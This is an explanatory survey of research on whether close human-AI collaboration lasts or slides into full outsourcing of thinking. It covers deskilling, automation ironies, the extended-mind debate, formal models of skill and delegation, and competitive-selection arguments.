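# Whether close human-AI collaboration lasts or drifts toward full outsourcing of thinking under competitive pressure

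## What it means to think together with an AI, and what would count as drift

Human-AI collaboration is work that a person and an AI system do jointly, from drafting letters to diagnosing patients. Older software mostly left the thinking to its user. A spreadsheet adds up a column, but the user decides which column matters. Systems built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own) can also propose which column matters, give reasons and respond to objections. Someone who works with such a system all day may come to share the thinking with it. That arrangement may last, with the person keeping their own ability to think through the work, or it may lead to *full outsourcing*, in which the AI does the thinking and the person contributes nothing that changes the result.

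### A demand forecast as an example

In *coupled modelling*, a person and an AI system jointly build, question and revise one picture of a problem, each changing what the other does next. For example, an analyst at a drinks company must forecast next summer's demand for bottled water. She decides which regions and months to cover and whether to include a rival's new plant. The AI drafts a forecast from past sales and weather. She compares the draft with her own picture of the market and finds the figure for one coastal region too high, because a hotel chain there has just changed supplier. The AI's revised draft shows that the same chain buys in two regions she had not thought about, so she revises her own picture too.

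The phrase "thinking together with an AI" has no settled source, though several research groups describe something close to it. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes a "joint cognitive system", in which two cognitive agents collaborate and the human keeps the leading role. One of its cases is a single pilot flying a large airliner with an AI co-pilot. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) use the term "symbiotic cognition" for a person and an AI that form one unit and constrain each other. *CogInstrument* (2026) describes a working system for planning tasks. The system lays out the user's reasoning as a graph that both the user and the language model work from, so the user can correct the reasoning as well as the finished plan.

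How would an observer tell that two parties are coupled? *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) offers a formal condition:

$$P(H_{t+1} \mid do(A_t := a')) \neq P(H_{t+1})$$

Here $A_t$ is the AI's state at one step and $H_{t+1}$ is the person's thinking at the next. The *do* means that an experimenter sets the AI's state directly instead of waiting for it to vary. If the experimenter changed the AI's draft and the analyst's next thoughts stayed the same, the analyst and the AI would not be coupled. The paper also requires that the same change affect this user differently from other users.

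An analyst who copies every draft would satisfy the inequality perfectly, because any change in the AI would also appear in her. The paper lists adaptation in both directions as a separate criterion, and the direction from person to AI matters more for outsourcing. Outsourcing is complete when changing the person's judgement, with the AI held fixed, no longer changes the forecast.

### Three quantities

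The *delegation share* is the fraction of a person's or firm's thinking tasks that they hand to AI. *Unaided skill* is how well the person does the task without AI. *Human contribution* is how much better the person and AI do together than the same AI alone. If $V$ is the quality of the result, unaided skill is $V(\text{person})$ and human contribution is $V(\text{person and AI}) - V(\text{AI})$. For example, if the AI's demand forecasts are off by 12% on average, and the analyst and AI together are off by 9%, her contribution is three percentage points, regardless of how well she forecasts alone.

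It is tempting to treat these as one dial, with more delegation meaning less skill and less contribution. They can come apart:

- An analyst hands nine forecasts in ten to the AI, makes the tenth by hand and compares the two. Her delegation share is high and her skill may well hold.
- Her colleague glances at every forecast and signs it. The company's records show a person involved each time, but his contribution is zero.
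- Another colleague can no longer fit a seasonal curve, yet she still telephones the hotels and learns things that no dataset holds. Her unaided skill has fallen and her contribution has not.
- A fourth analyst is as good as ever, but a new version of the AI catches everything he used to catch. His contribution disappears with his skill intact.

The delegation share also combines different ways of delegating. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) distinguishes manual work, pure delegation, and verified delegation, in which the worker checks what the AI returns. Two people with the same share can differ in whether they check. In medicine, Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that two encounters with an AI may end in the same decision even though the clinician did more of the thinking in one than in the other. He adds that success with assistance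 may conceal weaker performance without it. A researcher interviewed by JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, sees deskilling where AI replaces mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" where it demands effort. That observation is partly anecdotal, but it gives a reason to measure skill directly, with the AI switched off, instead of inferring it from usage figures or the quality of the joint work.

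### Human, cyborg and AI periods

How much people contribute when working with AI depends on the domain and changes over time. In 2023 Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed that each domain can pass through up to three periods. In the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI systems, which are at most a little helpful. In the *cyborg period*, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of the two outperform either alone. In the *AI period*, the AI does about as well as the team, and what the person adds is negligible or even harmful. Kulveit and Hadshar gave chess as an example of a finished transition and thought programming and trading were arguably still in the cyborg period then. Some domains may never reach an AI period, and others may jump to it with hardly any cyborg period.

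One way to tell the periods apart is to ask how someone with $1,000 for a project should best split it between human labour and AI. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, both should get some of the money, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse.

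A person can contribute and still fail this test. An analyst who slightly improves a forecast, for example, may lose her place in the budget because the same money spent on more computing would improve it further. Somebody also has to decide what belongs to the core of the project, and it is unclear whether that includes the people who tell a capable AI what they want. The budget split applies only to one project at today's prices, and keeping people in practice counts for nothing in it unless the budget also covers the days when the AI fails.

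The periods help separate three causes of drift that people often confuse. People hand over thinking because it is easier, because rivals who hand over more would otherwise beat them, or because the AI has become better at it than they are. If our analyst stops contributing while her domain is still in its cyborg period, the forecast gets worse, and the explanation has to be convenience or competition. If she stops once the domain is in its AI period, the forecast does not get worse, although she may lose something herself.

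### Where the arrangement could end

Four end states are possible.

| End state | Delegation share | Unaided skill | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting collaboration, skill kept | Settles short of everything | Holds | Stays above zero |
| Lasting collaboration, skill lost | Settles, probably high | Falls | Stays above zero, through goals, context or private knowledge |
| Gradual handover | Creeps up to everything | Usually fades along the way | Shrinks to zero over years |
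| Sudden handover | Jumps | May be intact on the day | Drops to zero at once |

In the mathematics of changing systems, a *steady state* is a condition that a system stays in once it gets there, which here means a combination of skill and delegation. A *tipping point* is a boundary between conditions that lead the same system to different steady states. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner who may settle into high or low skill depending on where they begin. Two analysts who differ only slightly in their first month could therefore end up with very different levels of skill. A steady state can also disappear. In one version of the model in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), weakening the link between reasoning and stored knowledge removes the stable healthy state, so a person who had been holding steady can no longer stay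 there. An outside observer may therefore be unable to tell whether a collaboration that has lasted five years is at a steady state or drifting slowly toward a tipping point.

### Losing a skill, and never having it

*Cognitive offloading* means passing a mental task to an outside aid, and people have done it since they first wrote things down. One possible harm is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill someone once had through lack of practice. The word also has an older sense, a fall in the skill that a task requires, which *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives first. The two senses need to be kept apart because a job can stop requiring a skill overnight while the person doing it keeps that skill for years.

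*Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes a trainee doctor whose AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses, and compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Never-skilling is harder to spot than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier performance to compare with. Greengrass adds *mis-skilling*, in which clinicians absorb the AI's errors into their own later reasoning. Greengrass also distinguishes ordinary offloading from metacognitive offloading, in which the clinician also stops judging whether the reasoning is good enough. An analyst who lets the AI do the arithmetic is doing ordinary offloading. If she also lets it decide when the forecast is finished, she gives up the judgment she would have used to notice errors.

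Most of this worry predates current AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens in process plants and on flight decks when a machine does the work and a person stands by as the *fallback*, someone kept able to do the task when the machine fails or is unavailable. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner's output swings back and forth around the target. Such skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the machine fails. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the process.

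Knowledge of the process also fades, because recall depends on frequent use and because people build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Even an expert needs time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A standby operator called in an emergency does not have that time. Having operators watch the plant continuously does not solve the problem either, because nobody can attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

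The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training that person. An AI that gets one forecast in five wrong keeps an analyst in practice, but the analyst loses that practice if the error rate falls to one in two hundred.

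Bainbridge also foresaw a generational problem. The people monitoring the new automated systems in 1983 were former manual operators, and the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Those generations would face never-skilling, in which people never learn the skills, rather than deskilling. Her paper is an argument based on studies of industrial operators, so it cannot show how quickly analysts or doctors lose their skills. One of her examples suggests that people don't always take the easy way. At an automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

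### Whether the loss matters if the tool is always there

A well-known argument in philosophy suggests that losing unaided skill may be no loss. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, claim that when a person and an external object interact closely enough, they form a "coupled system" that counts as a cognitive system in its own right. Their main case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Otto looks up a museum's address in the notebook and walks there, while Inga remembers the address and does the same. They argue that Otto's belief about the address is partly in the notebook, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for Inga. The argument depends mainly on three features of the case: Otto consults the notebook constantly, can easily get the information in it, and automatically endorses what he finds there.

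Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that the person and the resource in such systems can be separated too easily. They grant that the brain's portable resources are of interest in their own right. But brains also fail when people are asleep or drunk, and nobody concludes that Inga loses her beliefs when she falls asleep. Their test is whether the resource is generally available when the person needs it. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) extends this view to current AI systems and describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of our basic nature. By this argument, testing the analyst without the AI would be like testing Otto without his notebook. Her low score would be real, but it would describe only part of the system that does her work.

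The reply is that someone must still check the tool and replace it when it fails. Otto once accepted for himself what is in his notebook, a fourth feature that Clark and Chalmers mention but leave open whether to require. An AI's forecast contains conclusions that nobody had accepted before it produced them. Gutoreva and colleagues add that earlier technologies spread mental work around but left interpretation and validation to people, whereas generative AI also does the evaluating. The features that make the tool part of the mind then become a weakness. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) even requires, for true partnership, that the person use the AI's outputs without complete independent verification. In Clark and Chalmers's paper, Twin Otto's notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. He goes there, finds no museum and presumably corrects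 the page. The drinks company learns months later, when its warehouses are full, that its forecast was wrong, and by then it may have nobody who can explain why.

The extended-mind view is persuasive when the tool is dependable and its errors show up quickly and do little harm, as with a pocket calculator. It is much weaker when errors surface late or an outage would do serious harm. Even then, the reply to it requires only that enough analysts keep their skills. Gutoreva and colleagues likewise see more danger in unstructured delegation than in deskilling itself.

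### How competition could enter

Maintaining a human fallback costs money now, and any benefit comes later. *Competitive pressure*, meaning the loss of customers, jobs or promotion to rivals who delegate more and the short planning horizons this produces, discourages that spending. A firm that skips practice can charge less or deliver sooner than its rivals. An analyst who checks every draft finishes fewer forecasts before her appraisal than one who doesn't. Managers judged on this year's results have reason to cut practice whose benefits will go to their successors. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this trade-off. Routing work through the worker lowers current output, because the worker is slower than a functioning AI, but it builds skill the worker carries into the next period. The worker may also leave and take that skill along, which could discourage a firm from paying for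 practice, though firms that want skilled recruits might equally have to offer it. Some over-delegation happens even without rivals. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker and the institution value a good result differently, and a worker who bears the effort of checking but receives little of the benefit can rationally delegate more than the institution would like.

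## Models of one worker and one AI: when skill holds and when it collapses

Deskilling can reinforce itself. As a person's skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, which gives her a reason to delegate more and practise less. Several papers from 2026 model this loop with equations and work out where it ends. They leave out rival firms, so their results show how much drift could arise between one person and one AI. In a common notation, $S$ is the person's unaided skill, $D$ is the share of work she delegates, and $A$ is the AI's skill.

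### When delegation responds to results

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, by Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi, follows a learner through a long series of similar tasks. She does some herself and gives the rest to the AI, and an evaluator scores them all. Skill runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. Her expected error on a task is $(1-S)^2$ and the AI's is $(1-A)^2$. Her skill changes over time according to

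$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S(1-S)\big[(1-D)(1-S) - f\,D\,S\big]$$

The term $(1-D)(1-S)$ represents learning, which is fastest when she does most of the work herself and still has much to learn. The term $f\,D\,S$ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of work she delegates and the skill she has to lose, and $f$ sets its strength. The factor $S(1-S)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1.

Suppose a company rule fixes the delegation share. Learning and forgetting then balance at a single level of skill:

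$$S = \frac{1-D}{1-D+f\,D}$$

If $f$ is 2, an analyst who must hand over a tenth of her forecasts ends up with a skill of 0.82, and one who must hand over half ends up at 0.33, whatever skill they started with. Final skill falls as the share handed over rises, but there is no tipping point.

Without such a rule, people can change how much they delegate when they see the results. Huang and Vishnoi therefore add a second equation, in which the learner delegates more whenever the AI's work scores better than her own:

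$$\frac{dD}{dt} = k\,D(1-D)\big[(1-S)^2-(1-A)^2\big]$$

Here $k$ is how quickly she reacts. Under both equations, the learner ends up either with full skill, delegating nothing, or with no skill, delegating everything. A third steady state between these two is a *saddle point*, which the system approaches from some directions and leaves in others. A ball can rest at the top of a mountain pass in the same way, but a small push sends it into one valley or the other.

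At the saddle point, the learner is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change her delegation share, and at that share learning just offsets forgetting. If she delegates slightly more, her skill falls below the AI's, the AI's results look better than hers, and she delegates even more. Delegating slightly less has the opposite effect. A curve through the saddle point separates the starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. The curve rises with skill, so it takes a lower starting delegation share for a beginner to lose all skill than for an expert, but an expert who starts by delegating heavily enough also loses it.

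When $f$ is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.5, the saddle point is at a human skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of 0.33. When the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle point is at a human skill of 0.8 and a delegation share of 0.11. A better AI therefore raises the skill a person needs to hold her position and lowers the share of work she can safely delegate.

Suppose an analyst with a skill of 0.5 delegates 20% of her forecasts. With the weaker AI, she is below the 33% boundary for her skill, so she moves toward full skill. If her employer switches to the stronger AI, the same delegation puts her above the boundary, which is 11% for someone with a skill of 0.8 and no higher for her. She then drifts toward delegating everything. The drift looks like progress at first, because her skill still improves while she does most of the work herself. By calculation from the equations, her skill starts to fall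 only once she delegates a little over 30%.

Huang and Vishnoi also compare the learner with someone who starts at the same skill and never uses AI. If the AI starts out more skilled than both, delegating can improve the learner's results at first, but the person without AI always overtakes the learner, at the latest when her skill reaches the AI's. For a starting skill of 0.4, the limit calculated from the skill equation is 0.7 time units with an AI of skill 0.5, 5.1 with one of 0.8 and 21.7 with one of 0.95. The benefit can therefore last much longer when the AI is good, and a short trial would record only the gain.

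The size of the eventual loss, however, depends on the AI's skill. The loss is measured against a person who practises until she is perfect, and someone who has outsourced everything makes the AI's errors. On the paper's scale, those errors are 0.25 at an AI skill of 0.5, 0.04 at 0.8 and 0.0025 at 0.95. With a very good AI, the learner loses nearly all her skill but the quality of the work hardly suffers.

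In one steady state the person has stopped using the AI, and in the other she has outsourced her thinking completely, so neither is a collaboration. This is because each task goes to either the person or the AI, and nothing in the main equations lets them do better on a task together than either would alone. In one variant, the quality of delegated work also depends on the person's skill, because a skilled user writes better instructions. But the joint skill is still a weighted average of the two, so it can never exceed the better one. The model therefore covers only how tasks are divided between a person and an AI, which is one part of coupled modelling.

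Huang and Vishnoi find the same two outcomes in several other variants of the model. They prove the main result in full, but support the results for these variants partly with simulations. If people overestimate the AI, more starting positions lead to full outsourcing. If people learn something from reading the AI's work, skill in the low-skill state rises above zero, and reaches half of the AI's skill when this learning is as strong as forgetting. An AI that is good at some tasks and poor at others has the same effect as one that is equally good at all tasks and has the same average error.

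The drift in this model happens because the AI has become better than the person, and competitive pressure plays no part. Huang and Vishnoi note that their measure of error could also include time and effort, in which case convenience would contribute too.

### A gain followed by a loss

Some people would delegate less if they knew what it did to their skill. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask what happens when the person who decides on AI use does know. Output at any moment is

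$$y = (1-D)S + \big[\alpha + \beta S - \gamma D\big]D$$

The part $(1-D)S$ is work the person does alone. The rest comes from using AI. The number $\alpha$ is the gain that does not depend on the worker's skill: a template that anyone can fill in has a high $\alpha$. The number $\beta$ is the gain that grows with skill, as when an experienced analyst gets more out of an AI's draft because she can see which figure is wrong. At $\beta = 1$, her skill counts for as much in AI-assisted work as in work she does alone. The number $\gamma$ makes each further piece of delegation less useful than the last. Skill follows

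$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\big[\bar S(1-D) - S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ is the highest skill the worker can reach and $\kappa$ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she keeps her delegation share constant, her skill settles at $\bar S(1-D)$, so handing over a tenth of the work costs a tenth of her potential.

The decision-maker chooses $D$ to maximize total output over time, giving less weight to later output. The *discount rate* $\delta$ is how quickly that weight falls. A rate of 0.1 corresponds to a planning horizon of about ten years, and 0.33 to about three.

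A simple case has $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\bar S$ all equal to 1 and $\kappa$ equal to 0.3 per year. A fully skilled worker without AI then produces 1. The best delegation share works out as

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{0.3}{\delta + 0.3}\right)$$

The fraction is the value of the future output that delegation destroys. It is 0.75 at a discount rate of 0.1 and 0.48 at 0.33, so the more impatient decision-maker uses about twice as much AI. The figures below are calculated from Caosun and Aral's formulas.

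| | Discount rate 0.1 | Discount rate 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation share | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output just after adoption | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Lifetime value to a worker with a discount rate of 0.1 (10 without AI) | 10.16 | 9.97 |

In both columns, output jumps on the first day and then sinks below its old level as skill wears away. Long-run output here is $1 - D^2$, so any use of AI lowers it. The patient decision-maker already expects this decline, so warning her about deskilling would not change her choice. She adopts AI because about seven years of higher output outweigh a small permanent loss that starts later.

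Caosun and Aral reserve the term *augmentation trap* for a worse outcome, in which the worker's lifetime value falls below what it would have been without AI. This can happen only if someone else chooses her AI use, because a worker choosing by her own discount rate could always choose no AI. If her manager sets her AI use to suit a three-year horizon, her lifetime value is 9.97 instead of 10, a loss of 0.3%. The manager gains about 7% by his own reckoning and will have moved on before output falls below its old level.

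The paper's example uses an AI that rewards skill more ($\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1.3$). A manager with a three-year tenure chooses a share of 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's long-run skill is 14% lower under the manager's choice than under her own. Workers can also be the impatient ones when promotion depends on this quarter's output.

The trap can also arise without a difference in horizons, because skill may be worth something to the worker that her employer ignores, such as the ability to change jobs. A software engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to resist a workflow that erodes her coding skill than an engineer in a company town does.

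This is one way competitive pressure could cause drift, since rivals may be the reason a manager looks only three years ahead. The model does not show that rivals have this effect, because it has only one firm and one worker, and the discount rate is an input.

### What the AI adds with and without skill

Caosun and Aral divide workplaces into five regions by their values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

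| Region | AI use in the long run | Output compared with no AI | Caosun and Aral's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Partial | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| III | Full | Lower | Customer-service scripts |
| IV | Partial | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | Full | Higher | Data entry, standard letters |

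These jobs are only illustrations, since nobody has measured $\alpha$ for any of them. The same job can also fall into different regions depending on how the employer builds AI into the work.

In the simple case with a discount rate of 0.1, the decision-maker starts using AI once $\alpha$ passes 0.75, but long-run output improves only once $\alpha$ passes 1.25. Between these values, adopting AI is rational but lowers long-run output. With a discount rate of 0.33, this range runs from 0.48 to 1.52, about twice as wide.

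A better AI can therefore move a workplace out of the harmful region without restoring anyone's skill. At $\alpha = 1.3$ the patient worker delegates more than before and her skill settles at about 0.73, but output ends slightly above 1. At $\alpha = 2.75$ the AI is so good that she outsources all her thinking to it, and her skill goes to zero even though output rises to 1.75.

The value of $\beta$ matters more for whether collaboration lasts. When $\beta$ is above 1, skilled workers use the AI more than unskilled ones. A heavy user loses skill, which makes the AI less useful to her. She then uses it less, and her skill recovers. All workers with the same potential end up at the same partial delegation share. This is a lasting collaboration at reduced skill, which Huang and Vishnoi's equations cannot produce.

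When $\beta$ is below 1, the least skilled workers gain most from the AI and use it most, so they lose practice fastest and come to rely on it even more. If this effect is strong enough, workers split permanently into two groups. With the settings used in Caosun and Aral's main chart, partial delegation stops being stable once $\beta$ falls below about 0.83. Every worker then ends up either avoiding AI or delegating everything, depending on her starting skill. For collaboration to last, a worker's skill must matter almost as much when she works with AI as when she works alone.

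Caosun and Aral illustrate the split with workers whose potential skill is 5. Those who start below 1.67 fall to zero and the others reach 5. The split itself is better supported than the figure of 1.67, which looks too high. Their rule gives that figure for a decision-maker who ignores future skill altogether, and their exact formula fails at these settings because it requires the square root of a negative number. A decision-maker who did count future skill would delegate less at every level, so fewer workers should fall to zero.

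A workplace may also move from one region to another. Caosun and Aral suggest that $\beta$ can decline as users get used to an AI and stop questioning it, especially if it tends to agree with them. An employer can raise $\beta$ by, for example, having lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's. This slows the work, so a manager with a short horizon has little reason to do it.

### A threshold in AI capability

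Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a more dramatic claim. They put a number on the level of AI capability beyond which human skill collapses: about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. In the common notation their equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r(S+\varepsilon)(1-S)(1-D) - f\,S\,D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\big[g(A-S) + c\,D\big]$$

Park and colleagues' model closely resembles Huang and Vishnoi's, with two differences. Learning requires some existing skill, so a person whose skill has collapsed must rebuild it from a small remainder $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01. People also imitate each other through the term $c\,D$, which raises delegation when others delegate. As the average share of delegated work rises, a person must outperform the AI by a wider margin before she takes work back. Imitation is different from competition, because nobody in the model loses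 a customer or a job by delegating less.

In these equations alone, the skilled state survives until the AI's capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues found the lower threshold of 0.85 in a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, in which the AI could take on 70% of tasks and was unavailable 5% of the time. Average skill ended above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Chance variation pushes some of the simulated people across the tipping point early, and each one who crosses raises the average share that the others imitate. Under other settings, the threshold lay between 0.82 and 0.92. The threshold therefore depends partly on how much randomness the simulation contains, and nobody has measured the equivalent randomness in real workplaces.

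Park and colleagues also place AI models on the scale by dividing their scores on four professional and academic tests by the scores of human experts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is at 0.86, or 0.83 under a less generous reading of its bar-exam result, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is at 0.96. Test scores are a poor measure of ability on the job, and Park and colleagues treat these values as upper limits. If the values were accurate, professional work would have crossed the threshold about three years ago.

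The rates of forgetting come from four earlier studies of school pupils, doctors performing colonoscopies, users of satellite navigation, and pilots. Park and colleagues take one figure for the decline from each study and choose the rate that reproduces it. Any curve with one adjustable number can pass through one point, as they acknowledge, so the agreement is not evidence for the equation. Some of the conversions are also loose. For example, 38% of pilots failed a test of awareness, and they count this as a 38% loss of skill.

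A more demanding test is to fit the skill equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters shared by all countries, the equation accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 results. But the fit uses internet access as a proxy for delegation, so it tests only the skill equation and cannot show whether a tipping point exists. Other things also changed in those schools over the two decades. Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model.

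They also claim, with even weaker support, that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to get its skill back. In their own skill equation, relearning starts slowly but speeds up as soon as some skill returns. At the rates they fitted to the school scores, regaining half of full skill from nothing takes about twice as long as losing half of it under complete delegation. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI recovers half of the lost skill in 2.3 years. In these models, skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating.

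Some simulations in *The enrichment paradox* interrupt people's use of AI. At an AI capability of 0.90, average skill ended at 0.13 if the AI never failed and at 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised skill from 0.16 to 0.31. That is still less than a third of full skill, though Park and colleagues describe the requirement as preserving 92% more capability.

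### From one worker to a firm's staff

A firm can replace a worker who loses her skill if someone is still training new workers. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the augmentation trap to a firm with junior and senior staff. It builds on the April 2026 version of Caosun and Aral's paper, which they have since revised. In the model, juniors do routine work that written instructions can describe, while seniors do work that depends on experience. The AI covers the routine work from the start and gradually covers more of the seniors' work, mostly because its vendor improves it. A manager with a three-year horizon decides how much each group uses the AI.

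The firm first needs fewer juniors, because AI raises output most on the tasks they do. In the main scenario, the number of juniors is lowest in 2027. Their share of the staff later rises, from 58% to 66% by 2035, as juniors with AI take over tasks that used to need a senior. Meanwhile, the firm trains too few successors to its seniors. Juniors become seniors only by practising without help on work that the AI does not cover, and there is less and less of that work.

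From 2032 the firm has fewer seniors than it needs. It loses 1.5% of its output by 2035 and 9% by 2050, while its capacity for work that the AI cannot do falls by 41% to 79% over the same period. This is never-skilling across a whole firm, and it would not appear in the accounts for years.

The dates deserve little confidence. Catrinescu assumes a speed at which firms adopt AI, and she has no measurement of how fast AI takes over work that needs experience, which she calls the least certain number in the model. She also assumes that seniors keep their full skill while using AI, despite citing evidence against this. The order of events, with juniors squeezed first and seniors scarce later, depends less on these numbers, but it requires that assisted work teaches juniors little of what seniors know. If juniors learn judgement by discussing an AI's reasoning on difficult cases, the shortage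 of seniors could be much smaller.

### Assumptions that decide the outcome

In Huang and Vishnoi's model and in the equations of Park and colleagues, the skilled state is stable only while the AI performs below the best human level, because people in these models take work back only when they do it better than the AI, and nobody can do better than an AI with a skill of 1. The safe zone is already tiny before that point. With an AI skill of 0.99 and $f$ at 2, the saddle point lies at a delegation share of half a percent. If AI reaches the best human level in a field, both models end in full outsourcing from any ordinary starting position.

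But that conclusion follows from the assumption that performance alone decides who does a task. The equations don't account for a person who practises because she enjoys the work, or an employer who pays for a fallback. Neither model can represent a person who is worse than the AI at a task but still improves the result, as the drinks-company analyst does when she telephones the hotels. Caosun and Aral's model allows for this through $\beta$, and in that model collaboration can last even when the AI is powerful.

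All the models of individual workers also begin by treating skill as one number. The analyst may forget how to fit a seasonal curve while she gets better at questioning suppliers, and with a single number that change has to count as either a loss or a gain. When Huang and Vishnoi add a second skill, their model still has the same two outcomes. In Park and colleagues' model, people can move the time they save on one skill to another. Average skill then rises slightly above its starting level, but only until the AI becomes good at both. Caosun and Aral concede that a programmer who loses fluency in a programming language may gain skill in designing systems, which could leave her better off even in Region II.

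Huang and Vishnoi pick an illustrative value for the strength of forgetting, and Caosun and Aral do the same for $\kappa$. Caosun and Aral also assume that long-run skill falls in exact proportion to delegation, and their main result depends heavily on this assumption. If the patient worker in the simple case delegated an eighth of her work but lost only a sixteenth of her skill, output would settle at about 1.05 and the long-run loss would vanish. A worker who still does seven forecasts in eight may well get enough practice to lose even less.

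Using a tool may not reduce skill at all. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews of calculator use in classrooms, one by Hembree and Dessart covering 79 studies and one by Ellington covering 54. Both found that pupils who used calculators improved in arithmetic operations and problem solving. A calculator does much less of the thinking than current AI does, so the result may not carry over to AI. Still, the reviews show that the forgetting term needs evidence for each tool and each way of using it.

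### Measurements that would test the models

Testing these models requires measuring people's unaided skill, because output rises at first in both the harmful and the beneficial regions. Huang and Vishnoi propose recording which tasks people delegate, giving them randomly chosen tasks to do alone, and scoring the AI by itself on the same kind of task. A researcher could use these records to estimate the rates of forgetting and delegation, locate the boundary between the two regions, and check whether people who start on opposite sides of it diverge.

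Caosun and Aral have begun to measure $\beta$ using ratings of how much judgement an occupation requires. Among seven experiments, these ratings separate the three in which AI helped weaker workers most from the two in which it helped stronger workers most. This result supports the distinction between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but does not test the predicted loss of skill over time.

| Model | What to measure | What would count against it |
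|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Delegation share, unaided skill and AI-only scores for the same people over many months | People on opposite sides of the boundary end up alike, or many settle at partial delegation |
| Caosun and Aral | Unaided skill every six months, with AI use or managers' bonus periods assigned at random | Heavier use does not lower unaided skill, or short bonus periods do not increase use where the model places a firm near Region II |
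| Park and colleagues | Skill among people using AIs of different capability, and again after the AI is withdrawn | Skill declines gently with no sudden drop, and recovers as fast as it fell |
| Catrinescu | Time juniors spend on difficult work without AI, and how many become seniors | Firms whose juniors rely on AI keep producing seniors at the old rate |

Testing workers without the AI would also show a loss of skill sooner than tracking their output would. In the simple case with a three-year horizon, output takes four and a half years to fall below its old level. After one year, output is still about 13% above that level, but the worker's unaided skill has dropped by about 7%.

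## Models of competition: how rivals speed up or slow down the handover

The models of one worker and one AI leave out rivals. Writers on AI risk have argued for several years that rivals push each other to hand over more of their thinking to AI. In 2026, economists and physicists put parts of this argument into equations, but in some of their models competition protects skill.

### The argument from selection

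Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies the logic of evolution to companies and armed forces in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution requires variation, a way to pass traits on, and a link between traits and success. Organisations differ in how much they hand over to AI, they copy each other's methods, and those that hand over more may work faster and at lower cost. If so, delegation spreads even when no manager wants AI to do all the thinking.

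*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to whole societies. People have influence over companies and governments because those institutions need their work and judgement. AI that replaces the work also weakens that influence, but an organisation that holds back from using it risks losing to others that don't. Both works are mainly about losing control of AI and of institutions, a larger matter than losing a skill, but both rely on the claim that competition favours whoever delegates most.

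A standard formula from evolutionary theory shows what that claim requires. Let $D$ be a firm's delegation share and $g$ its growth rate, and weight each firm by its share of the market. If every firm keeps its own delegation share fixed, the average share $\bar D$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar D}{dt} = \operatorname{Cov}(D, g)$$

The covariance between delegation and growth is positive when firms that delegate more also grow faster. Suppose two firms each have half the market. The first delegates 50% of its thinking tasks, the second delegates 90%, and the second grows five percentage points a year faster. The average delegation share, weighted by market share, rises from 70% to about 75% after ten years, so selection through growth alone is slow. The average rises much faster if the first firm goes bankrupt or copies the second.

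The formula is only arithmetic. The premises that turn it into a forecast of full outsourcing are all empirical:

- Firms differ in how much they delegate, and the differences last long enough for competition to act on them.
- Firms that delegate more do better, and this stays true all the way up to full outsourcing.
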